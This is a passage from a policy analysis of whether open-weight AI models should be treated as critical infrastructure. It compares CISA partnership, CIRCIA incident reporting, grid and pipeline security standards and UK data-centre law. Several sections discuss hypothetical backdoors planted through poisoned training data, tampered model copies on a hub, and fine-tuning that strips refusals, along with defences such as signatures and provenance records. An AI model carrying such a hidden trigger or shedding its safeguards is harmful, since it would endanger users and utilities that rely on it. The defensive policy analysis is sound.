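CISA's free services would help the developer most before release, when scans or penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) might find a way into its network before an attacker did. In joint exercises, the developer, hub and providers could practise withdrawing a flawed model. The developer could also learn what to look for from intelligence about groups that tamper with training data. The hub would benefit for longer, because an attacker who took over the developer's account there could replace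 the genuine files at any time.

CISA's services examine networks, staff and buildings, and a vulnerability scan would not find a trigger phrase inside a model's weights. Finding one would require testing the model itself, which is closer to federal pre-release review. The developer may not need designation to use CISA's services, since it could arguably request them as part of the information technology sector. Designation would mainly give it higher priority for those services, as it did for election officials in 2017.

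### The case for voluntary partnership, and its limits

Partnership seems to be the part of designation that best fits open-weight models. Unlike a binding security standard for deployed models, it does not require developers to control copies they cannot see. It leaves people free to publish and alter models, which should make it easier for open-source developers to accept. Election systems are also decentralised, and their operators feared federal control, yet every state had joined the information-sharing centre within two years of designation. A few companies could do much of the work, because warning one hub and ten providers might protect more users than signing up thousands of individual members.

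The main objection is that partnership does not affect those who don't take part. Most counties did not use the scans, although they had good reason to protect their own elections. A hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned version has less to gain from taking part. A developer in China would probably not join a council that a US security agency controls, and someone who downloads a model to plan an attack certainly wouldn't. Partnership can spread warnings and secure the organisations that take part, but it cannot make a careless developer test a model or stop a determined abuser from using one.

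A hub might also hesitate to join because people who suspect designation would serve surveillance, as Boguslaw's sources do, would want to know whether the hub shared its download records. Legal protection alone may not reassure a hub's users, since the election technology companies stopped sharing information with CISA even though the PCII programme protects voluntary submissions.

The government can also withdraw from a partnership. In September 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency planned to hire about 250 people, roughly a quarter of the number it had lost. Adding AI developers to CISA's list of priorities would not by itself pay for more staff to help them. If CISA then dropped the work, the 300-person developer would have to buy its own security testing, as Minnesota did.

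## The duty to report cyber incidents under the US law of 2022

Election offices could turn down CISA's help, and most local ones apparently did, but reporting would be mandatory for organisations covered by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed the law in March 2022 because no single agency could see the attacks taking place across all sectors. A covered organisation must tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI companies to report under this law, so CIRCIA is the clearest guide to what designation might require of an open-weight developer.

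### A law waiting for its rule

Congress left the details to CISA, including which organisations must report and which incidents count. CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024 and then had eighteen months to finish it. It missed that deadline in October 2025 and a later target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). It does not seem to have been published since.

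Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Everyone else may do so voluntarily.

The government has not released the final text, so the 2024 proposal is still the best guide to it. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that nobody outside government knows how far CISA has revised the proposal. At public meetings in June 2026, companies urged the agency to narrow the proposal. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) report in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that CISA repeatedly asked for specific wording but promised no changes. They expect the requirements to stay much the same.

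### Who has to report

CIRCIA is part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which limits the duty to organisations in a critical infrastructure sector. Under CISA's proposal, an organisation in one of the sectors must report if it meets either of two tests:

- **Size.** It is larger than the Small Business Administration's limit for a small business in its industry. The limit is a number of employees in some industries and an annual revenue in others.
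- **Activity.** It does something on CISA's list, whatever its size. The list includes running a hospital with at least 100 beds, supplying water to more than 3,300 people, and making voting systems.

CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations. Poireault reports that the largest group on the activity list is some 72,000 defence contractors, who already report incidents to the Department of Defense. Morrison Foerster objects in *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for "Critical Infrastructure" Entities* that the definition covers almost all US critical infrastructure. Many speakers at the June meetings wanted CISA to drop the size test.

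CISA expected these organisations to file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, an average of less than one each. It estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion, including $1.4 billion for industry. Industry's largest cost would be reading and understanding the rule.

### Which incidents count

CISA defines a cyber incident as an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information on it. A threat that has not yet materialised is not enough. The organisation must report the incident if it leads to any one of four kinds of impact:

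1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's own systems or networks;
2. a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes;
3. a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services;
4. unauthorised access to its systems, or to non-public information in them, through a compromised cloud or hosting provider, a compromised firm that manages its systems, or a supply chain compromise, in which an attacker gets at something those systems depend on.

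The words "substantial" and "serious" leave room for judgement. CISA would normally expect a report if an attack made a service unavailable for an extended period or if someone stole data on a large scale, but not if a public website went down for a few minutes. Brief unauthorised access to a highly sensitive system, such as the server that controls logins across a network, could require a report. Tests that the owner requested do not count.

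Fein and colleagues point out that the affected systems need not be critical infrastructure themselves. Several speakers in June therefore warned that CISA would receive a flood of low-value reports.

### Deadlines, records and enforcement

The 72 hours begin when the organisation "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, so a company that discovers a year-old intrusion has three days from forming that belief. The 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment begin when the organisation pays, and the duty applies even if the attack itself was too minor to report. An organisation that pays within the 72 hours may file one report covering both the incident and the payment.

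The report must describe the affected systems, the dates, the damage, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences in place. It must also include samples of any malicious software and whatever the organisation knows about the attackers. Few victims know all this after three days, so the organisation has to include only the information it has. It must then send updates promptly when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must keep the relevant logs, messages from the attackers and forensic reports for at least two years after its last required report.

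If CISA suspects that a covered organisation has failed to report, it first sends a request for information. If the reply is late or inadequate, the director may issue a subpoena once 72 hours have passed since the request. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish defiance as contempt. Federal contractors also risk losing government work. The proposal sets no fine for a late report, though lying in a report is a crime. The U.S. Code exempts state, local and tribal governments from these enforcement powers, so if a city owned the water utility in the example release, CISA could not enforce the duty to report.

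An organisation's report is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, courts cannot admit it as evidence, and regulators generally cannot act against the organisation on the basis of the report alone. These protections do not cover the incident itself or anything CISA has to obtain by subpoena.

CISA passes each report to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours and uses what it learns to warn other organisations. Prosecutors may use a report to pursue those responsible for the incident.

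Many organisations already report to other agencies, and grid and pipeline operators have their own reporting rules. A company could skip the report to CISA if it had to give another agency much the same information in much the same time, and the two agencies had agreed to share it. The proposal did not name any existing requirements that would qualify. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

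### Would designation add any developers?

A large AI developer such as OpenAI or Google would probably have to report under the proposed rule without any new designation. It arguably belongs to the information technology sector already, and the rule would cover any organization in a critical infrastructure sector that is above the small-business size limit.

The 300-person developer in the example release is less certain to be covered, because it might count as a large business under one industry code and a small one under another. Even as a small business, it would be covered if it knowingly supplied software or services to the federal government, or if it sold, licensed or maintained software with direct access to computing or network resources. The developer could argue that weights are numbers loaded by other people's software, and so are not software themselves. That argument would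 be weaker if the developer also maintained the program that runs the model, or an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer.

Designating AI as a sector would end disputes over whether a developer belongs to any sector, but it might not extend CIRCIA automatically. Congress defined the covered sectors by reference to Presidential Policy Directive 21, which President Obama issued in 2013 and NSM-22 has since replaced. If the president created a seventeenth sector by memorandum, a company that belonged only to that sector could argue that Congress had never included it. Once the final rule is out, CISA will have the power to amend it, so it could cover AI developers more directly by adding a test for them within the information technology sector.

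Fein and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the final rule will cover companies outside the United States. If it does not, the duty would apply to the American developer in the example but not to the Chinese developers of some of the most capable open-weight models.

### Five events

The table shows how the reporting duty would probably apply under the proposed rule if the developer, the hub and the ten inference providers all counted as covered organisations. Its answers are inferences, because no official has applied the rule to cases like these.

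| Event | Who would have to report | What the government could do with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights before publication | The developer | Investigate the theft and warn other developers about the method |
| A tampered copy appears on the hub | The hub, if an intruder broke into its systems; otherwise perhaps only a covered user whom the copy harms | Warn users and ask the hub to remove the file |
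| Someone finds a hidden backdoor after release | The developer, if an intruder planted it through the developer's systems; a covered user, if an attacker exploits it | Issue a public alert and look for other victims |
| A criminal uses the model to attack a hospital | The hospital | Trace the ransom, pursue the criminal and warn other hospitals |
| Someone posts a fine-tuned version without safeguards | Nobody | Nothing under CIRCIA, because there would be no report |

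Theft before publication fits the rule best. The weights are still secret, they sit on the developer's own servers, and CISA says that a "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically count. The fourth kind of impact might also apply if the developer kept the unreleased files in a private area of the hub and the thief broke into the hub to get them. An intruder who could copy the weights might also have been able to change them, so the developer would have good reason to check the files before release, even if it planned to publish the following week and might argue that it had lost little. CISA could advise the developer to wait, but CIRCIA gives the agency no power to order a delay.

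Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copying them is no longer an incident, because the licence gives everyone permission. If an intruder broke into the developer's network and stole customer records or the weights of its next model, the developer would still have to report it.

A tampered copy is a harder case because it can reach a hub in two ways. An attacker might break into the hub's systems and replace the genuine files, which would damage the integrity of the hub's data. The hub would probably have to report this if the model was popular. Or the attacker might open an ordinary account and upload a doctored copy under a similar name. The hub's systems would then be working as designed, and the upload might violate only its terms of use.

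The developer has a weak claim to be a victim in either case, because the altered files are on someone else's computers and the originals were already public. The developer might have to report if an attacker took over its account on the hub and stopped it from distributing the model, since that could count as disrupting its ability to deliver goods. The report would be useful because it would have to list any suspicious files. CISA could then publish each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, and anyone with a copy could check whether it matched.

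In the backdoor case, the duty depends on how the backdoor got there. Suppose an outside researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes the example model give dangerous advice. If the developer then finds that an intruder altered its training data, it has suffered a loss of integrity and must report within 72 hours, even if the intrusion happened long before release. If the attacker instead planted the poisoned text on public websites, where the developer collected it in the ordinary way, nobody broke into the developer's systems, and the developer could reasonably argue that there was no incident. The researcher has no duty to report in either case.

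The software from the water utility's supplier would contain the same backdoor. Until someone used the trigger phrase, the backdoor would arguably be a flaw and not an incident, because the rule requires actual jeopardy. Under CIRCIA, the utility would have to report if someone used the phrase and the software then seriously affected the safety of the water supply. EU law has a separate duty to report certain software flaws.

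Suppose a criminal runs a private copy of an open-weight model, uses it to write convincing emails and malicious code, and locks a hospital's patient records. The hospital would clearly have to report the attack, but no one else would. A hospital with 100 beds must report within 72 hours, and again within 24 hours of paying any ransom. Its report would describe the emails and the code but probably not the model, because the hospital would have little way of telling that a model had written them.

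The developer would have nothing to report, because its systems would be untouched. If the criminal had used one of the ten inference providers instead, the provider would probably have no incident either, because it would have served a paying customer in the normal way. But it might have records the police could request.

Finally, suppose a hobbyist trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and posts the result on the hub. Nobody has attacked anything, and although the hobbyist may have broken the licence, if it contains an acceptable-use policy, that does not put anyone's information system in jeopardy. Even CIRCIA's provision for voluntary reports would be a poor fit, because it covers cyber incidents and ransom payments, not models that might one day help to cause them. Laws written specifically for AI may treat the release differently.

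### Why the developer rarely has an incident

Under CIRCIA, an organisation reports damage to its own systems or operations. This suits a bank or a power company, because an attacker usually has to break into the company to turn its equipment against the public. But a criminal can use a published model to attack a hospital, for example, without breaking into the developer's systems. The hospital, not the developer, then has the duty to report.

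The developer often has no way of knowing about the attack either, but knowing would not create a duty to report it. If the police told the developer that its model had written the malicious code, it would still have no incident of its own. The same is true of a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because CIRCIA does not address the misuse of open or closed models. But a company with a closed model can examine its customers' requests and voluntarily report what it finds. The developer of the example release has no such records, except for any customers it serves itself.

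This arrangement can reasonably be defended. The hospital has the logs, the malicious files and the ransom note, which investigators need most urgently. A duty on developers to report misuse would either have no effect, because they cannot see it, or encourage them to monitor users, which is largely impossible with open-weight models. It would also send more reports to an agency that has lost many of its staff.

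### How far the supply-chain criterion reaches

The strongest argument against this reading relies on the fourth kind of impact. CISA treats a cyber incident in a system's supply chain as a supply chain compromise if it gives an attacker a way to endanger that system, even if the attacker has not used it yet. The incident can happen "at any point during the life cycle". An open-weight model built into a utility's software is plausibly part of that software's supply chain, as are the hub that stored the model and the developer that trained it. The first three kinds of impact also apply whatever the cause, and CISA names supply chain compromise as one possible cause.

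On this view the rule reaches well beyond the developer's own network. Suppose an intruder put a backdoor in the example model before release and later used it to get into the systems of several covered organisations. The developer would have to report the original intrusion once it found out, and each victim would have to report its own. Individual victims might not realise that the model was the cause, but CISA could compare the reports, notice that every victim used software built on the same model, and warn other organisations. It could start doing this without a list of the 500,000 downloads.

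This argument is convincing for tampering, but text that an attacker had posted on public websites might not qualify, because the definition requires a cyber incident somewhere in the supply chain. The duty falls on the organisation that suffers the access, not on the supplier through which it came. Victims can help CISA find the common cause only if they know which model their software contains.

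The attack on the hospital was not a supply chain compromise either. The criminal's copy of the model was never part of the hospital's systems. The model was intact and did what the criminal asked, so there was no compromise to trace back to the developer. However broadly CISA reads the fourth criterion, it covers only models that someone has corrupted, which excludes this kind of misuse.

### What CISA could change without Congress

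A duty to report misuse of a model, or its release without safeguards, would need a new law. The U.S. Code sets minimum requirements for a reportable incident, and CISA accepts that its rule may raise that threshold but not lower it. Adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors would not create this duty, because designation affects who might have to report but not what counts as an incident.

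Under the existing law, CISA has more freedom over what reports contain. The proposal lets it request further information through its online form, so it could ask victims whether an AI model was involved and, if they knew, which one. CISA introduced a new version of its voluntary reporting form in November 2026. According to Mascellino, the form includes questions about whether an incident involved malicious software, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking or an insider.

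Adding a question about AI to incident reports would take little effort and would not require designating open-weight models as critical infrastructure. The question would help most when the model was part of the victim's own software or left traces in the attacker's code. If a criminal attacked a hospital and used a private copy of a model only to write the emails, the hospital would probably have to answer that it did not know whether AI was involved.

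A developer that was unsure whether the backdoor in its model met the threshold for compulsory reporting could report it voluntarily. The U.S. Code exempts voluntary reports of cyber incidents from freedom-of-information laws, as it does compulsory ones. A confidential report would let CISA start looking for victims while the developer prepared a corrected model.

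## Power grid and pipelines: mandatory security standards

CIRCIA sets no protective standards, so an AI developer could report every incident to CISA on time and still have poor security. Electricity companies and pipeline operators must meet such standards. Congress created a permanent system for the grid after a blackout, and a transport agency issued emergency orders for pipelines within weeks of a ransomware attack. In both cases the legal power came from an ordinary statute, not from the sector's designation as critical infrastructure.

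### From the 2003 blackout to binding rules

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room, so the operators didn't realise how much of their system had failed. The failure spread through eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. The blackout was accidental, but a joint US-Canadian task force found that utilities had broken the industry's voluntary reliability rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

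Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, certify an outside body to write and enforce the standards. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry organisation behind the earlier voluntary rules. NERC drafts the standards, and FERC approves them or tells NERC to change them.

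The security standards are called critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008, more than four years after the blackout, according to its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). The standards cover large power plants and the high-voltage network but not local distribution. In June 2025 they applied to about 1,673 US organisations, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

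### How the grid grades its systems

Each company must list the computer systems that the grid depends on. A device counts if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. Companies must count that harm even if another facility could take over, presumably because an attacker might disable both.

The company then rates each system by its importance. *The Lighthouse* explains the ratings. It is guidance from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that enforce the standards for NERC. Major control centres rate high, other large control centres and larger substations and generators rate medium, and everything else rates low. For example, a control centre that runs power plants with a combined capacity of 1,500 megawatts on one regional grid rates at least medium.

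High- and medium-impact systems have to meet most of the standards:

| Control | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Access | Limit who can enter buildings and networks, train those people, and withdraw access when they leave |
| Patches | Look for new security patches at least every 35 days, then within 35 more days install the relevant ones or write a dated plan to reduce the risk |
| Malicious code and logs | Detect or block malicious code, and keep security logs for 90 days where technically feasible |
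| Changes | Record each device's approved configuration, track changes, and check that new software is authentic before installing it |
| Suppliers | Assess security risks when buying equipment and software, and control suppliers' remote access |
| Recovery | Keep a plan for restoring systems and test it at least every 15 months |
| Incidents | Notify CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre within an hour of confirming a reportable attack |

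Low-impact systems have fewer requirements, but regulators have been adding more. In 2023 FERC approved controls on suppliers' remote access to these systems (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023). In March 2026 FERC approved further rules on verifying remote users, protecting their login details and detecting malicious traffic. It reasoned that an attacker who hit many low-impact sites at once could do far more damage than the rating of any one site suggests. Two members of the public objected that companies would have to detect intruders but not respond to them promptly. FERC replied that the standard already requires a response plan, and left deadlines to later work by NERC.

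The patch rule has been criticised as both too demanding and too lax. A commentary on Energy Central questions whether companies need to check every version of every product every 35 days, and argues for concentrating on the greatest risks. But a company can obey the rule and still leave a known flaw open for 70 days, or longer if it writes a plan instead of installing the patch. In September, Starks (2026) reported in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* that the FBI was urging organisations to patch continuously, according to risk, because AI was helping attackers.

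Changing the standards takes years. In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to approve revisions accommodating virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several. FERC approved eleven revised standards in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). A similar process for AI could easily produce rules for models that few people still used by the time the rules took effect.

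### Audits and fines

NERC and its regional bodies learn of violations from scheduled audits, spot checks and companies' own reports. FERC has also led some audits each fiscal year since 2016. Its auditors request documents, interview staff, watch them work and inspect equipment. They rely heavily on paperwork, so a company has to follow each procedure and keep evidence that it did.

Preparing for an audit can lead a company to find and report its own violations. In one case from April 2019, a company found ten this way and reported all of them itself, most of them after the notification letter arrived, according to NERC (2019).

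FERC can fine a company up to $1,584,648 per violation per day under its penalty table, adjusted for inflation in 2025. Actual fines are usually much smaller. The best-known case is a $10 million settlement over 127 violations, which NERC announced in January 2019 without naming the company. *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified it as Duke Energy, citing industry sources. The previous record was $2.7 million, for a California utility that had left sensitive grid diagrams on the public internet for ten weeks.

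The violations went back to 2015. NERC's allegations included an inaccurate inventory, failures to follow change procedures and missed annual training, according to Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019). NERC blamed a "lack of management engagement, support, and accountability". The fine was about $79,000 per violation, which is little for a company with more than seven million electricity customers. The settlement also required the company to create a central compliance department, involve senior managers more closely and hold annual drills, which may have mattered more than the fine.

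### Pipelines after Colonial

Until 2021, pipeline operators had only voluntary security guidelines from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which didn't track who followed them.

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline discovered ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, on its business computers. A group called DarkSide had got in with a stolen password for an old remote-access account. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines for about a week as a precaution, and drivers along the East Coast queued for petrol. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

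TSA issued its first emergency directive before the end of that month and another in July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the two directives required critical pipeline operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their weaknesses and take prescribed protective steps. TSA could act this fast because Congress had given it the power to issue emergency orders when it created the agency in 2001.

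Operators complained that some of the prescribed steps did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to set required results and let operators propose how to achieve them in a plan for TSA to approve. For example, operators had to keep an intrusion in their office network from reaching the pipeline controls. SecurityWeek reported that a later version kept this approach and required operators to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans each year.

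These rules remain temporary. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty TSA directives for pipelines and railways since then, apparently including renewals and revisions, because GAO counted five that TSA had "issued, revised, and extended". In November 2024 the agency proposed a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, which would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipelines. Most would need an annual security evaluation, a TSA-approved plan and independent assessors. TSA had not finished the rule by June 2026, five years after the attack, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the Trump administration's drive to cut regulation could delay it further.

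### Did security improve, and at what cost?

The evidence is mostly about compliance. In the 2025 fiscal year, FERC's auditors found that most of the companies' security processes met the mandatory requirements, but some gaps remained. Some companies had left small generators out of their calculations, so they might have rated a control centre too low and followed the wrong rules for it. The auditors had seen companies running more than 500 small generators that together exceeded the 1,500-megawatt threshold.

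None of Duke's 127 violations caused a power cut, but this is weak evidence either way because attackers may not have found the gaps. There is no compliance baseline for pipelines, because TSA never tracked how many operators followed its earlier guidance. Mandates also don't guarantee compliance. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reported that federal agencies had not met mandatory security requirements for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

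FERC expects the new paperwork for low-impact systems to cost each organisation $14,938 over three years, or about $25 million in total. Small organisations would also spend about $19,000 each on putting the controls in place. TSA's proposed rule would cost $2.14 billion over ten years across pipelines, railways and buses, or about $730,000 a year per operator. A pipeline operator would probably pay more than this average, which includes 71 bus companies that would only have to report incidents. A university laboratory that publishes models probably couldn't afford a cost like that, though a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could.

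### The grid's controls before publication

Until the developer in the example release publishes the weights, it controls its model much as a utility controls its equipment, and most of the grid's security requirements make sense for it.

*Inventory* comes first. The developer can list its training servers, its datasets and every saved version of the weights. If the developer later learned that one batch of data was poisoned, the list would show which models were trained on it.

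*Access control* also fits. A closed-model company has to stop outsiders from reading its weights, but the developer of the example release will soon give its weights away, so it should care more about who can change them. It could let only a few employees alter the training data or the final files, withdraw their access when they leave and watch for unusual activity inside the network. FERC approved a standard for monitoring inside the network in June 2025 and has already told NERC to widen it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025).

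NERC's *CIP-007-6*, which also contains the patch rule, lets companies rely on tools such as antivirus software to protect against malicious code. These tools might find an intruder's program on a training server, but not a poisoned training example, which is just text. The developer would have to check the data directly, for instance by recording where each batch came from, confirming that nobody had altered it since collection, and looking for phrases that recur suspiciously often. It could also probe the finished model for odd behaviour. None of these checks reliably finds a trigger phrase that nobody knows about, so an auditor could confirm that the developer had made them but not that the model had no hidden trigger.

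*Supplier checks* would apply to companies that sell data or rent computing power to the developer. They would matter most if the developer had built its model on someone else's published weights, because it would inherit any flaws in them and probably couldn't inspect the original training data. FERC's auditors have told electricity companies to take care when they rely on third parties for compliance, and the same advice would suit AI developers.

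### Controls that survive publication

*Change control* is still possible in a reduced form, because the developer can attach evidence to the files. A checksum, or hash, shows whether a file has changed. With a digital signature, the developer signs the file using a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the developer signed it and that it hasn't changed since. These checks work on every copy, without an internet connection or contact with the developer.

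A comparable rule already requires grid companies to check that software is authentic before installing it on important systems. Fortress Information Security's *A Guide for Streamlining CIP-007 and CIP-010 Compliance* lists this check among the grid's patching duties. The duty falls on the company that installs the software, which regulators can find. For the example release, that would be the supplier that put the model into the water utility's software, or the utility itself.

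A signature shows who published a file, not whether the file is safe. If an intruder had poisoned the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model. Checksums also stop matching after any change, even a harmless one. People often compress models to run on cheaper hardware, and every fine-tuned version differs from the original. Each person who altered the model would have to sign the new version and state which model it came from.

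Records of origin are the third thing that can travel with the weights. They can describe the training data, any earlier model and the changes made along the way. The developer has to compile them before release, while it still has this information. They help most after someone discovers a flaw, because a company can work out whether its version descends from the faulty one. But anyone can delete the record before passing a copy on, so a missing record should be a reason for caution.

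### Controls that lapse

*Access control* no longer applies to the weights themselves after release, but the developer must still guard its account on the hub and its signing key. An attacker with the key could pass off a doctored model as genuine.

The ten inference providers could keep 90 days of logs, but a private copy of the model sends nothing back to the developer.

A *patching* duty wouldn't work for the developer, who can't update other people's copies. Maintainers of open-source code have the same problem. The grid's rule applies to the company using the software, so an electricity company running the model would have to check for updates every 35 days. But the rule applies only where a source of patches exists, so users would have nothing to check if the developer went bankrupt or stopped supporting an old model. Replacing a model also takes more work than installing an ordinary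 patch, because the new version may answer differently on tasks unrelated to the flaw and the supplier would have to test its software again.

The hub and the inference providers can stop offering an open-weight model, but nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded, whereas a grid operator can disconnect a faulty device.

*Incident reports* continue for attacks on the developer's own systems. As under CIRCIA, they would not cover a criminal's use of a private copy.

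Grading would have to be repeated for each use of a model, so it makes more sense to grade the system that contains the model. The developer's servers would not meet the grid's 15-minute test, because nobody would lose power or water that quickly if they went down. The same weights might meet it inside software that controls pumps, and would be irrelevant on a student's laptop. The concern about many low-impact sites on the grid applies here too, because one hidden flaw could affect thousands of minor uses at once.

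### What copies protect against

Open-weight models are easier to recover than the grid. Electricity has to travel over particular lines and through large transformers that can take a year or more to replace. In 2003, the failure of some lines overloaded others and turned a local fault into a regional blackout. Copies of a model don't depend on one another in this way. If an attacker destroyed the developer's servers, the developer could download its own model from the hub and check it against a checksum stored elsewhere. A rule requiring backups would add almost no protection against this kind of loss.

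Extra copies of a model don't protect against a flaw they all share, so the grid's practice of ignoring redundancy when grading systems is useful here. The water utility would be safer if its supplier could switch to an unrelated model, or if its staff could run the pumps without AI. A recovery standard could require the utility to practise doing either.

TSA's experience with required results suggests how a regulator might write such rules. A results-based rule gives an operator flexibility only if the operator controls the result. A developer could choose its own way to ensure that no unauthorised person can alter the weights before release, and could show an inspector that it had done so. It could not ensure that nobody uses the model to attack a pipeline, because it has no means of preventing this once the files are public.

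### Do duties follow the first disaster?

Critics of designation could argue that binding duties replace voluntary guidance after the first disaster. Pipelines are the best evidence for this. They had been part of a designated sector for years with only voluntary guidance, but TSA replaced it with emergency orders less than a month after the Colonial attack, and those rules stayed in place.

The other cases fit less well. The grid's duties followed a disaster, but Congress took two years to pass the law and FERC took more than two further years to approve security standards. Chemical plants lost their binding standards but remain a designated sector. Election systems were designated in response to Russian interference, and nine years later the designation still carries no federal security mandate.

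Water systems are designated critical infrastructure and have been attacked repeatedly, but this has so far not led to binding federal cybersecurity rules. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued. In the summer of 2026 utilities in at least seven states reported cyber incidents, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*. One of two rival bills in Congress would give the EPA direct authority, and the other would set up an industry-led standards body like NERC.

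The deciding factor seems to be whether an agency already has the power to act, as TSA did. No US agency appears to have a similar emergency power over AI model developers, and adding AI to the list of sectors would not create one. A disaster would more likely lead to a new law, which could pass with or without designation. Designation might still affect the law's contents, because a lead agency and a sector council would have proposals ready.

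The type of disaster would also matter. Colonial was both the victim and the company whose old remote-access account had let the attackers in, so TSA had an obvious target for new rules. If a criminal used a private copy of the example model against a hospital, the security weakness would be the hospital's, and regulators might tighten the rules for hospitals first. The developer would more likely face demands for testing before release, because it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

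## Data centres and cloud firms: designating a supplier

An agency that cannot recall a published model might still regulate the companies that run it. Britain named its data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024 because other vital services depend on them, and in 2025 European regulators listed nineteen technology companies as critical to the financial sector. Inference providers resemble these companies because they sell computing on demand, so regulators could supervise them in a similar way. This approach suits published weights poorly, because a file does not provide a service that could be interrupted.

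### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to another in Bahrain damaged it. Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so that customers who spread their systems across zones can keep running if one fails. The Emirates region has three zones, and the strikes impaired two. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem reported disruption. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, which is harder for a bank that has to keep its data in the country.

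A bank's supervisor can inspect the bank, but the bank cannot protect a data centre that belongs to Amazon. Designating the supplier gives the state a direct relationship with the company that can protect the data centre.

### What Britain's designation brought at once

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, the first addition to the list since 2015. It set up a team of senior officials to monitor threats, gave operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and promised to coordinate the emergency services in an incident. Ministers presented the status partly as reassurance for investors.

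The designation set no security standard and created no duty to report attacks. Operators received help, as American election offices had in 2017, but binding duties required a separate law.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

That law is still unfinished, so data centre operators have no new obligations under it more than two years after designation. The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Many of the duties will then arrive in phases, through later regulations that the government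 has to consult on, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

The Bill amends 2018 regulations that already cover energy, transport, water, health and some digital services, including cloud computing. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill defines a data centre as the building together with its power, cooling and security. The law would therefore protect the facility where a model runs, regardless of which model it is.

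As introduced, the Bill covers data centres with a rated IT load (the power available to the computing equipment) of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner's business. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can power about a hundred such servers. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, to let the communications regulator Ofcom add smaller sites if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life.

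Large and medium managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems, would also come under the rules. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that these providers' deep access to customers' systems makes them attractive to attackers.

Covered companies would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Incidents that threaten a system's security would count even if the service kept running. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government broadened the test for what counts in September 2026 by widening the data that companies must consider. Data centre operators, managed service providers and digital service providers would also have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed and keep them informed.

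In the Bill as introduced, the maximum fine for serious breaches is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For lesser breaches it is £10 million or 2%.

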